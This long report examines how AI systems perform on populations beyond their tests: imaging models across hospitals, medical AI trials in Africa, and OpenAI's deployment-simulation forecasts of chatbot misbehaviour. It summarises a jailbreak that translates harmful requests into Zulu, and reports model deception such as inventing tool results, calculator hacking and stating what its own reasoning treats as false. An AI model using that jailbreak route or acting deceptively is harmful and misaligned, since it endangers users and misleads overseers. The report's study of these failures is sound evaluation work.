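The national results predicted the Leeds results well in both respects. The model with the highest AUC nationally also had the highest in Granada, but the runner-up there had ranked sixth in Britain. The loss of AUC in Granada ranged from 0.01 for that model to 0.12 for another, so subtracting a fixed amount from the British results would not have predicted the Granada results. Sensitivity fell most. At the threshold where the best model caught 69% of cases in the national collection, it caught 30% of those in Granada.

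The British and Spanish datasets also differed in their labels and images, so the patients' being Spanish may not explain the result. In the British data, an X-ray counted as positive if the patient had a positive swab between 14 days before the image and 28 days after it. In the Granada collection, the positive swab had to be within 24 hours of the image. The Granada images were also hand-picked and cropped, all came from one type of scanner, and 76 of the 426 positive ones looked normal to radiologists. Harkness and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the country.

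Anyone who knew the disease rate at Leeds could have predicted most of the drop there in the share of flagged patients who had COVID-19 before running the model. About 33% of the national test images were positive, compared with 16% of those from Leeds. Applying the best model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from the national collection to a population with a 16% disease rate gives a share of 30%. The actual share at Leeds was 34%.

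### The X-ray machine and the hospital

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, separated the effect of the hospital from that of its equipment. They trained a model to detect COVID-19 on 300 X-rays from a Fujifilm machine at one hospital in northern Spain, then tested it at a second hospital in the region, which used the same Fujifilm machine and two others.

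| Test images | AUC lost since training hospital | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Second hospital, Fujifilm | 9.8 points | Hospital |
| Second hospital, Carestream | 18.9 points | Hospital and image processing |
| Second hospital, General Electric | 33.5 points | Hospital, image processing and detector response |

At the second hospital, using the Carestream machine instead of the Fujifilm one lowered the model's score by a further 9 points, about as much as changing the hospital had. Using the General Electric machine lowered it by a further 24, and the model did no better than chance on those images. The order of these losses makes sense, because the General Electric detector converts X-rays into brightness on a linear scale and the other two use a logarithmic one. But the exact losses are uncertain, because each test set had only 94 images, and the Carestream ones came from just 44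 patients.

In the Leeds study, models trained at 25 centres did no worse on average at a new one, whereas a model trained on one machine failed completely on another at a neighbouring hospital. The training data from the 25 centres probably covered many kinds of machine, which may explain the difference. But adding variety can worsen results on the original machine. When the Spanish researchers replaced about a third of the training images with General Electric ones, the AUC on Fujifilm images from the first hospital fell by 8 points.

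### Whether fairness carries over

A system that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied models that used signs of patients' age, race or sex as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Correcting the shortcuts evened out error rates between groups on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at new hospitals. Models whose internal features contained less information about a patient's demographic group tended to stay fairer.

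The satellite results show the same failure on a larger scale. On images from the same period as the training data, Africa was one of the two regions where the model was most accurate. An audit of those images for regional bias would have raised no concern about Africa, but on images from a few years later, the model's accuracy was by far the lowest there.

Harkness and colleagues' results for ethnic groups at Leeds can mislead in the other direction, because infection rates differed between the groups. Among patients whom the best model flagged, 73% of Black patients, 52% of Asian patients and 37% of White patients had COVID-19, although White patients supplied most of the training images. But 52% of the X-rays from Black patients at Leeds were positive, compared with 24% for Asian patients and 17% for White patients. A model with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in all three groups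 would have produced shares of about 75%, 47% and 37%. Most of the model's apparent advantage for Black patients would therefore disappear at a hospital where infection rates were equal.

Some of the difference was real, since the models also missed fewer cases among Black and Asian patients. They missed more cases among women than among men, and the difference in AUC between the sexes was statistically significant for five of the ten models. Cropping the images to the lungs did not remove this difference.

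When outcomes are available, a simple correction can reduce bias. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) did this for both urban and rural areas by adding a separate constant to the predictions for each.

### Language models outside English and outside the West

With language models, the hidden group may be people who write in another language, or who write in English about unfamiliar circumstances. Older and smaller language models already showed the same pattern as image models. In the *WILDS* task of detecting toxic online comments, a standard model classified about 92% of comments correctly overall, but only 56% in the worst combination of identity group and correct answer. Salaudeen and colleagues tested 710 language models, from BERT to GPT-2, on similar comments. They found a set of 25,000 comments, nearly half the test data, on which better models tended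 to do worse.

Safety training has carried over poorly between languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data and translated the answers back into English. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try several such languages succeeded with 79% of them. These percentages don't describe current models. But the requests were the same in every language, so GPT-4's refusal rate in English did not predict its rates in the others.

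A model's accuracy can also differ between regions that share a language. *AfriMed-QA*, by Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2025), contains about 15,000 medical questions in English from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. The researchers tested 30 models, which scored clearly lower on its multiple-choice questions than on those from the American medical licensing exam. Models specialised in medicine did worse than general ones. Members of the public still tended to prefer the models' answers to clinicians' answers, so user satisfaction would not have revealed the lower accuracy.

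Rankings changed too, at least on some questions. For *Global MMLU* (2025), Singh, Romanou and colleagues prepared a widely used knowledge test in 42 languages and asked annotators which questions depended on cultural knowledge. About 28% did, and the models ranked differently on those questions than on the whole test. English and American scores therefore overstated how well models would do elsewhere and only partly predicted which model would do best.

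### Which differences predicted a drop

In the imaging studies, differences in equipment were the best warning sign that a model would perform worse. Performance fell most when the detector worked differently or the slides looked different, and a clinic can check for both before it has any patient outcomes. Disease rates predicted how many flagged patients would be ill, but they are less useful for predicting how well a model ranks patients.

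Language predicted a loss of safety in GPT-4. Care practices are harder to judge as a predictor from these experiments, because they usually changed along with something else. In the Granada data, for example, the labels depended on when patients had their swabs, but the images also differed.

Distance was a poor predictor, as the two neighbouring Spanish hospitals show, and so was the number of training examples. In the satellite land-use data, Africa and Oceania had the fewest images, yet accuracy on later images was lowest in Africa and highest in Oceania. The African images did show a very different mix of buildings and land uses from the rest of the world. A model can also do badly on groups that are well represented in its data. *WILDS* also examined a model of police stops in New York that did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the data. Training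 a model just on those groups didn't help, perhaps because biased policing had made their records less reliable.

These lists come from looking back at known failures, so they are easy to fit to the evidence. *WILDS* deliberately includes datasets in which performance fell and leaves out others in which it didn't, so its results show how large a drop can be but not how often one occurs. Every hidden group in these studies also had recorded outcomes, which the researchers needed to score the models. Models may perform differently in places with no surveys or digital archives.

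### An experiment that would settle the question

A better test would have people commit to their predictions before anyone collects the data. Researchers could choose 20 clinics unlike any site where the systems have been tested, and make sure they vary in equipment, disease rates, care practices and languages. Statisticians would use earlier external tests to calculate prediction intervals for each system's sensitivity at each clinic. Others would make label-free estimates from the clinics' own records, and local doctors would make forecasts too. Everyone would register a 90% interval for each result and a ranking of the systems. The clinics would then test the systems in silent trials, with a specialist's diagnosis for every patient.

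If a forecaster's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about 18 of the 20 should contain the true result for a given system. Fourteen or fewer would do so only about 1% of the time, provided that errors at different clinics are independent. The intervals should also be narrow enough to be useful, since one from 40% to 100% would nearly always contain the true result but would help nobody. The forecasts should also be more accurate than simply predicting that every new clinic will match the average of the old sites.

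The main obstacle is the number of patients needed. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about six points, each clinic needs 100 people with the disease. If the disease affects 2% of those screened, that means screening 5,000 people per clinic, or 100,000 in all. It would be sensible to start with a more common condition, since one that affects 10% of patients would require only 20,000.

The researchers should also write down beforehand how large a forecast error would change a clinic's decision. If the errors were usually smaller than that, clinics of these kinds could rely on tests done elsewhere. If they were often larger, each clinic would need outcomes from its own patients, even if the system had done well at other sites.

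## Should an untested system be used where care is scarce?

Until someone runs such an experiment, clinics have to decide whether to use systems whose accuracy for their patients nobody knows. People who would limit use to tested groups worry mainly about the harm an untested system could do, while those who favour release under monitoring worry more about patients who go without care in the meantime. A health district can compare the two harms if it is willing to state how bad each one is.

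### What each side says

The case for release rests on how little care patients have now. In rural Africa, community health workers are often a family's only contact with the formal health system, and they make complex clinical decisions with little electricity or internet (Last Mile Health, *AI in service of community health*, 2026). A system can help them without being as good as a specialist. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), every language model tested gave better answers than local clinicians on all 11 measures of quality, at less than a five-hundredth of the cost per answer. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, but still better than the clinicians. Ochasi, Djiberou Mahamadou and Altman (2024) call AI's potential improvements essential where millions lack adequate care. ICTworks, a website about technology in international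 development, argues that using AI in such places is a moral imperative, provided it supports health workers instead of replacing them.

Scarce care is also a reason to limit the use of an untested system. A city patient who gets a wrong result may see another doctor next month, but a villager may not see one for years, so nobody catches the mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care*, Soin, Odonkor and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 32 million Americans have no local access to essential spine care, but they warn that a tool's relevance to rural care doesn't make it ready for use. Developers built and tested most of these models in urban hospitals, and none of the tools in the review's summary table had external validation. Soin and colleagues call for tests in rural settings, and add that software can't make up for missing surgeons,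 ambulances or follow-up care.

Some people hold both views. In *Evolving tools*, an article from the US National Rural Health Association (NRHA), the association's chief operating officer hopes that AI will let rural hospitals treat more patients locally, but says that testing products' claims is a priority. ICTworks' *5 Questions to Ask of Every Digital Health AI Solution Design* repeats that refusing to use AI has an ethical downside, but criticizes the way people now treat the urgency of the problem as permission to spread unproven tools.

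### A thousand patients, twenty with disease

Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes attend a district's clinics each year, and 20 of them have eye disease that needs treatment. No one screens the patients now. An available AI system has a specificity of 90%, so it would wrongly refer 98 of the other 980 patients, but nobody knows its sensitivity in this district.

The district measures harm relative to one false referral, which means a lost day's work and a wasted appointment. It judges an untreated case to be 50 times as bad. It judges clearing a diseased patient to be 60 times as bad, because false reassurance may lead her to ignore later symptoms. These are value judgements, and another district could choose other numbers.

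| Choice | Diseased patients found | Cost this year | Cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Screen now, sensitivity is 90% | 18 | 218 | 218 |
| Screen now, sensitivity is 20% | 4 | 1,058 | 1,058 |
| Wait a year, test shows 90% | 0 this year, then 18 | 1,000 | 218 |
| Wait a year, test shows 20% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the table, 20 new patients develop the disease each year, and a case that nobody finds that year can no longer be treated. The second assumption exaggerates the harm of delay for a slow disease such as retinopathy, which doctors can often still treat a year later.

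The break-even sensitivity is the one at which screening costs as much as not screening. Let D be the number of diseased patients, f the number of false referrals, M the cost of an untreated case and R the extra cost of false reassurance. Screening saves M for each case it finds, and adds R for each case it misses and 1 for each false referral. At break-even, D × s × M = D × (1 − s) × R + f, which gives

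s = (f + D × R) / (D × (M + R)) = (98 + 200) / 1,200 ≈ 25%

Under these assumptions, even a poor system is better than nothing. But the result depends heavily on the inputs:

- If an untreated case were only 10 times as bad as a false referral, and false reassurance added 2, the break-even sensitivity would be 58%.
- With the original costs and a specificity of 73%, it would be 39%.
- If only 40% of referred patients went to the eye clinic, it would be 40%, because the others would gain nothing from a correct result.

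Each false referral may also do more harm as the number of false referrals grows. Suppose the eye clinic can see only 60 referred patients a year, in no particular order. At 90% sensitivity and specificity, the system refers 116 people, and about nine of the 18 correctly referred patients get an appointment. If specificity falls to 73%, it refers about 283 people, and fewer than four of the 18 get one.

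### When a local test is worth a year's wait

If the alternative really is no care, waiting for a test is hard to justify in this example. Waiting gives up a saving of 782 in the first year if the system is good, and avoids a loss of only 58 a year if it is bad. Even if the district thought a good and a bad system equally likely, waiting would be the better choice only if a bad system would otherwise stay in use for more than 13 years.

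The answer changes if patients already have some care. Suppose specialists at a distant hospital read the clinics' photographs and find 12 of the 20 cases, with as many false referrals as the system would produce. The system would replace the specialists, so its break-even sensitivity is now 60%. At 90% it would find six more cases a year than they do, and at 50% it would find two fewer.

A sensitivity of 50% is plausible. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of seven algorithms on nearly 24,000 American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

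Let q be the chance that the system is the bad one, and m the number of years it would stay in use before monitoring exposed it. Waiting a year for a decisive test is worthwhile if

m × q × 2 > (1 − q) × 6

If q is 20%, m has to be more than 12 years, but if q is 50%, it only has to be more than three. The dispute is therefore partly about how quickly monitoring would detect a bad system. A single small clinic might not notice one for years, whereas a network of clinics that re-reads photographs of cleared patients could notice within weeks and would have little reason to wait.

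The test can be small. Twenty patients with the disease are usually enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 50%, though too few to distinguish 85% from 95%. If the district accepts a system only when it detects the disease in at least 15 of the 20, it will wrongly reject a system with 90% sensitivity about 1% of the time and wrongly accept one with 50% sensitivity about 2% of the time.

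Statisticians have a general method for such decisions. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) calculates the average benefit lost by not knowing whether using a model does more good than harm, which is the most any test can be worth. In the example with q at 20%, using the system at once finds 4.4 extra cases a year on average (0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2). A district that knew whether the system helped would average 4.8 (0.8 × 6), so a test can add at most 0.4 cases a year. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of that maximum a study of a given size would deliver. The district can then weigh this gain against the cases it would miss while waiting.

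### Retinal screening trials in Rwanda and Tanzania

In the RAIDERS trial in Rwanda, software screened 823 people with diabetes and flagged 275 for referral. The researchers randomly assigned these 275 people either to hear the software's result at once or to wait three to five days for a human grader's result. Of those who heard at once, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited (p = 0.048).

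RAIDERS measured the effect of a faster answer, as Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) explain in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*. It could not show whether the software was accurate. The comparison included only people who had been flagged, so it left out patients the software missed, and it counted a healthy person's unnecessary trip as a success.

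The Tanzanian trial had a more demanding main outcome, the share of patients needing a referral who reached the eye clinic within eight weeks. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to randomise individual patients to immediate software results with face-to-face counselling, or to the existing service, in which a trainee eye doctor grades the photographs and patients hear by phone or text message some weeks later. Experienced graders from the English screening programme decided who needed a referral, so a patient whom the software wrongly cleared would usually count against it.

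The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports trial results for 2,378 people. Of those who needed a referral, 35.9% attended in the software group and 18.2% in the other group. They took an average of 10.9 days to attend in the software group and 36.9 in the other. This is good evidence that the new service brought more patients to treatment. However, nearly two thirds of the patients in the software group who needed a referral still didn't attend, and the trial was too small to show whether fewer people lost their sight. A system that referred everyone could also raise attendance among patients who needed a referral, so the number of false referrals matters too.

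The software, SELENA+, had already been tested in Zambia, where its sensitivity was 92% and its specificity 89%. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test of four commercial systems on photographs from 689 people in the Kilimanjaro region. SELENA+ again had a sensitivity of 92%, but its specificity was only 73%. The two studies may have defined referable disease differently. If they used the same definition, a Kilimanjaro programme that relied on the Zambian figures would have expected 110 false referrals per 1,000 healthy patients and got about 270.

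From these figures we can estimate the break-even sensitivity for the Tanzanian service, below which it would have brought in fewer patients than the old service. If SELENA+ detected 92% of cases in the trial, about 39% of the people it correctly referred attended. At that attendance rate, the break-even sensitivity is about 47%. The real threshold is higher because this estimate leaves out false referrals and false reassurance.

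Leigh and colleagues combined six studies, including RAIDERS but not the Tanzanian trial. They found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI screening (95% interval 1.18 to 3.03), but rate this evidence as low-certainty. The gains were largest where few people had attended before. Several programmes also added reminders or help with booking. A human grader at the clinic could also give immediate results, though few programmes have one.

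### Language models in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi in 2025. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o that commented on their notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

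The tool improved the clinicians' notes, and experts more often rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. It cost four cents per patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with a similar tool in the same network. So far, the better notes have not led to a clear improvement in patients' health. The trial found no sign of serious harm, but Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The clinics were urban, private and regularly audited, so the result may not apply to a rural public clinic.

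In an earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics. They found actively harmful advice in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 records, the tool led the clinician to remove a risk completely. These counts don't measure how serious each error was, so they don't show that the tool did more good than harm.

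In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a similar tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and then revised the plan. A physician examined the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, 491 of them with properly blinded ratings.

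Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the advice was helpful. Academic doctors who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were hardly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The models that outscored local clinicians on written answers may therefore not improve care.

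### Better than what?

None of these four studies compared AI with no care at all. In most places, it is therefore still an assumption that AI is better than no care, and that no care is the alternative. Before choosing a system, a district could survey a few hundred people with diabetes about whether they had an eye examination in the past two years and what happened to those with eye disease. If existing care finds most cases, the system has to do better than that care. In *Evolving tools*, a surgeon who also works for the AI company Viz.ai says that a stroke network using AI in Kentucky kept 93% of its patients local. We can't tell how much the AI contributed without knowing how many would have stayed local anyway.

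A system can also replace care that covers more than the system was built to detect. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania* notes that the software doesn't detect glaucoma, which a human grader would catch. If a programme dismissed its graders, patients with glaucoma could lose their sight even if results for diabetic eye disease improved. Keeping a grader to check a sample of photographs would reduce this risk and also provide the monitoring data.

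### Consent and a fair share of the benefit

Patients at the clinics bear the risk of a field test, while the developer and patients elsewhere may gain much of the benefit. The clinics' patients should at least know this and be free to refuse. In Tanzania, staff read the information sheet aloud, and people who couldn't sign could give a thumb print. In Kenya, 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined to take part.

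Consent means less if patients who refuse get no care. In the Nigerian study, a physician treated every patient and nobody acted on the model's advice, so no one had to accept an untested tool to be treated. This is harder to arrange where there is no physician, but specialists could read the photographs remotely during a silent trial. The delay would then also do less harm than the table assumes.

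Patients should also benefit from the test. Tanzania's health ministry was a partner in the trial and has committed to using AI in eye screening in several regions. A district with less influence could agree to host a test only if it gets continued access to the system at an agreed price and everyone found to have the disease is treated.

People harmed by a delay in adopting a system rarely appear in any report. In the example with no existing care, a system with 90% sensitivity would find 18 patients a year who otherwise go undiagnosed, and no regulator receives an incident report about them. Patients whom a system wrongly clears are just as easy to overlook. A district should estimate how many people go untreated if it postpones a system, and look for missed cases if it uses one.

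### What would change each side's mind

People who favour limits should be more willing to accept early use if a survey showed that patients had no other care, a small local test found sensitivity well above break-even, and the programme could treat the people it referred. People who favour release should be more willing to wait if existing care already found most cases or if false referrals were filling the specialist's appointments. They should also be more willing to wait if there were evidence that a wrong all-clear makes people delay seeking help, because that delay would raise the break-even sensitivity.

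A trial in rural and semi-urban India could inform both sides of the debate about language models. DecenTrialz's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Model (LLM)-Enabled Nurse Treatment Planning*, a registry entry updated in February 2026, describes a plan to enrol 672 adults and compare a nurse using a language model with a doctor giving standard care. The main outcome is a score for the quality of care. If the nurses do about as well as the doctors, it will be harder to argue that villages without a doctor should wait. If the nurses do clearly worse, they will still need to be compared with the care those villages have now.

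## Forecasting a frontier model's behaviour from past conversations

A company that releases a chatbot has a problem much like the health district's. After release, people bring the model tasks that nobody at the company thought to test. The gap between testing and use is widest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because people try them on almost anything.

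Developers usually write test prompts by hand, generate them with another model, or select real prompts that made an earlier model misbehave. These tests can show that a model can give a harmful answer, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use. A model that fails on 10% of deliberately difficult prompts might fail on one ordinary prompt in a thousand or one in a million, depending on how many ordinary prompts are that difficult. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to estimate, before a model is released, how often it will fail in ordinary use.

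### A new model instead of a new population

Unlike the rural clinic, which uses the same model on different patients, a company that replaces one version of a chatbot with the next has a new model but mostly the same users. It also has records of what those users ask.

Let x be a conversation up to the user's latest message, and e(x) the chance that a model misbehaves in its reply. The district knows its model's average error over the source population, Σ p(x) e(x), and wants the average over a different population, Σ q(x) e(x). The company wants the new model's average over the conversations people will have with it, Σ q(x) e_new(x). It can run the new model on conversations people had with the old one, which gives Σ p(x) e_new(x). The two averages will be close if people ask the new model for roughly the same things.

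The company also gets its labels faster than a clinic, which has to find out whether each patient really had the disease. A second language model can immediately check whether a reply breaks a rule, but this check doesn't measure what happened to the person who read the reply.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's procedure:

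1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
4. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
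5. Fix the grading instructions for each behaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The search in step 4 can turn up behaviour that no one had thought to test for. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues later ran their search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the real release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and one success doesn't show how many rarer behaviours the search would miss.

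### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were forms of deception or poor conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

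One test compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts" predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The challenging prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

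Three of the six cases where the challenging prompts failed to forecast the direction were ties on extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so they gave no forecast. In the ten cases where both methods forecast a direction, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times, which is a small advantage for so few cases. The ties show a weakness of hand-picked prompts, since extremist content in actual use rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from about 0.8 to 4.6 replies per 100,000.

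Predicting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
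| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for misreported tool results correctly predicted a threefold rise that the old rate did not suggest. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and it predicted a steep fall in a behaviour that more than tripled.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so a method can get a high correlation just by separating the common ones from the rare ones, and the old model's rates are enough to do that. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that each rate stays the same. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

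Williams and colleagues compared the two methods formally with a score that measures how surprising the real counts were, given the forecast. If a behaviour occurred in K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse than that of the unchanged old rates (p = 0.66). Three behaviours in the table account for most of this difference. The simulation gained a great deal on misreported tool results, and lost more than that on calculator hacking and on statements the model's own reasoning treated as untrue.

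The simulation came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A company can't tell before release which rates will change this much, so it can't use this result to choose between the simulation and the old rate for each behaviour.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, but only the first set, registered on 6 March, came before the model's release. The team then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the real results. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). After the revision and some later corrections, the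 simulation had a modest advantage over the challenging prompts (p = 0.047).

### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on real GPT-5.4 conversations once the model was in use. Let F be the original forecast, R the rate in this rerun and A the actual rate. Then

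A/F = (R/F) × (A/R)

R/F measures the effect of changed conversations, since R and F have the same model and test environment. A/R measures the effect of the test environment, since A and R have the same model and conversations.

If the environment had been perfect, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. Similarly, in the X-ray studies, changing the equipment often hurt performance more than changing the hospital.

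The small effect of changed conversations is less reassuring than it looks, because the old conversations came from users of the same product a few months earlier, and the two populations were bound to be similar. Even so, rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from adjustments OpenAI made to the product, but Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations.

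Faithful simulation is harder when the model acts as an agent, editing files or sending requests over a network. A realistic tool response may depend on the exact state of hundreds of files, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. A separate model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each task and tried to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model inventing the responses had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions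 of network services.

OpenAI used the method again in July, when its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. Only these two changes passed a lenient significance test, which about one in ten unchanged behaviours would pass by chance. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of only 1.2, so the environment had improved. But OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly, so step 6 failed for that release.

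OpenAI reported that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who is missing from the conversations

The 1.3 million conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
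- the programming interface (API), through which other companies build products on the model
- Codex and all employee conversations, apart from the separate coding study
- Temporary Chats
- conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process

The conversations used for forecasting therefore leave out a nurse who uses a hospital's Enterprise account, a teenager using a tutoring app built on the API, someone who asks about an embarrassing symptom in a Temporary Chat, and a farmer who sends a photograph of a diseased crop. The GPT-5.6 forecast still excluded conversations with images or other media. The coding study covered only OpenAI employees, and only tasks for which a full copy of the code existed.

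Like a held-out test set, deployment simulation can't reveal these gaps, because the forecast and the check after release both use conversations that have passed through the same filters. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies in the conversations that OpenAI samples, and in 200 of every 100,000 elsewhere. If 30% of all replies fall outside the sample, the overall rate is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 200 = 74 per 100,000. The forecast and the check would both give 20, so the method would appear to have worked perfectly.

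The grader can hide a gap in a similar way. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to judge replies both before and after release. If this grader missed most of the harmful replies in some language, the rates before and after release would be too low by the same proportion, so they would still agree.

Groups within the sample can also be hard to see. If 0.1% of conversations are in a particular language, a sample of 200,000 contains 200 of them. A behaviour that occurs in 0.05% of conversations would appear about 100 times in the sample. If it were 20 times as common in that language, those 200 conversations would contribute about two cases, too few to notice in the total. OpenAI publishes only overall rates, so readers can't tell whether the new model behaves worse for some groups of users, as GPT-4 did for people who wrote in Zulu.

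Some of these omissions have practical remedies. Software can be made to process attachments, and OpenAI could sample business conversations if its customers agreed. A hospital that reaches the model through the API could also run the test itself, by replaying its past conversations through the new version before switching to it. This would be local validation, with its usual limitation of small samples. If the hospital replayed 5,000 conversations and found no cases of some behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 60 per 100,000, by the rule of three. In GPT-5.4, 14 of the 20 behaviours had rates lower than that.

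There is no such remedy for people who have never used the product, or for uses that don't exist yet. People bring new tasks to a more capable model, so past conversations are least informative about the releases that change most. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about "step-changes" in what a model can do. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages, so it still relies on other tests for rare harms.

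Despite these gaps, the average rate is the right measure for some harms. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomed OpenAI's greater emphasis on real conversations, because a determined user's ability to coax a model into a hateful remark matters little if such remarks are rare in practice. This argument is weaker for harms that fall mainly on people outside the sample.

### Forecasting from conversations that are years old

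Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to the models ChatGPT used at the time to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with the real rates for each model.

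| Source of the conversations | Average error factor |
|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT use | 1.75 |
| WildChat | 2.44 |

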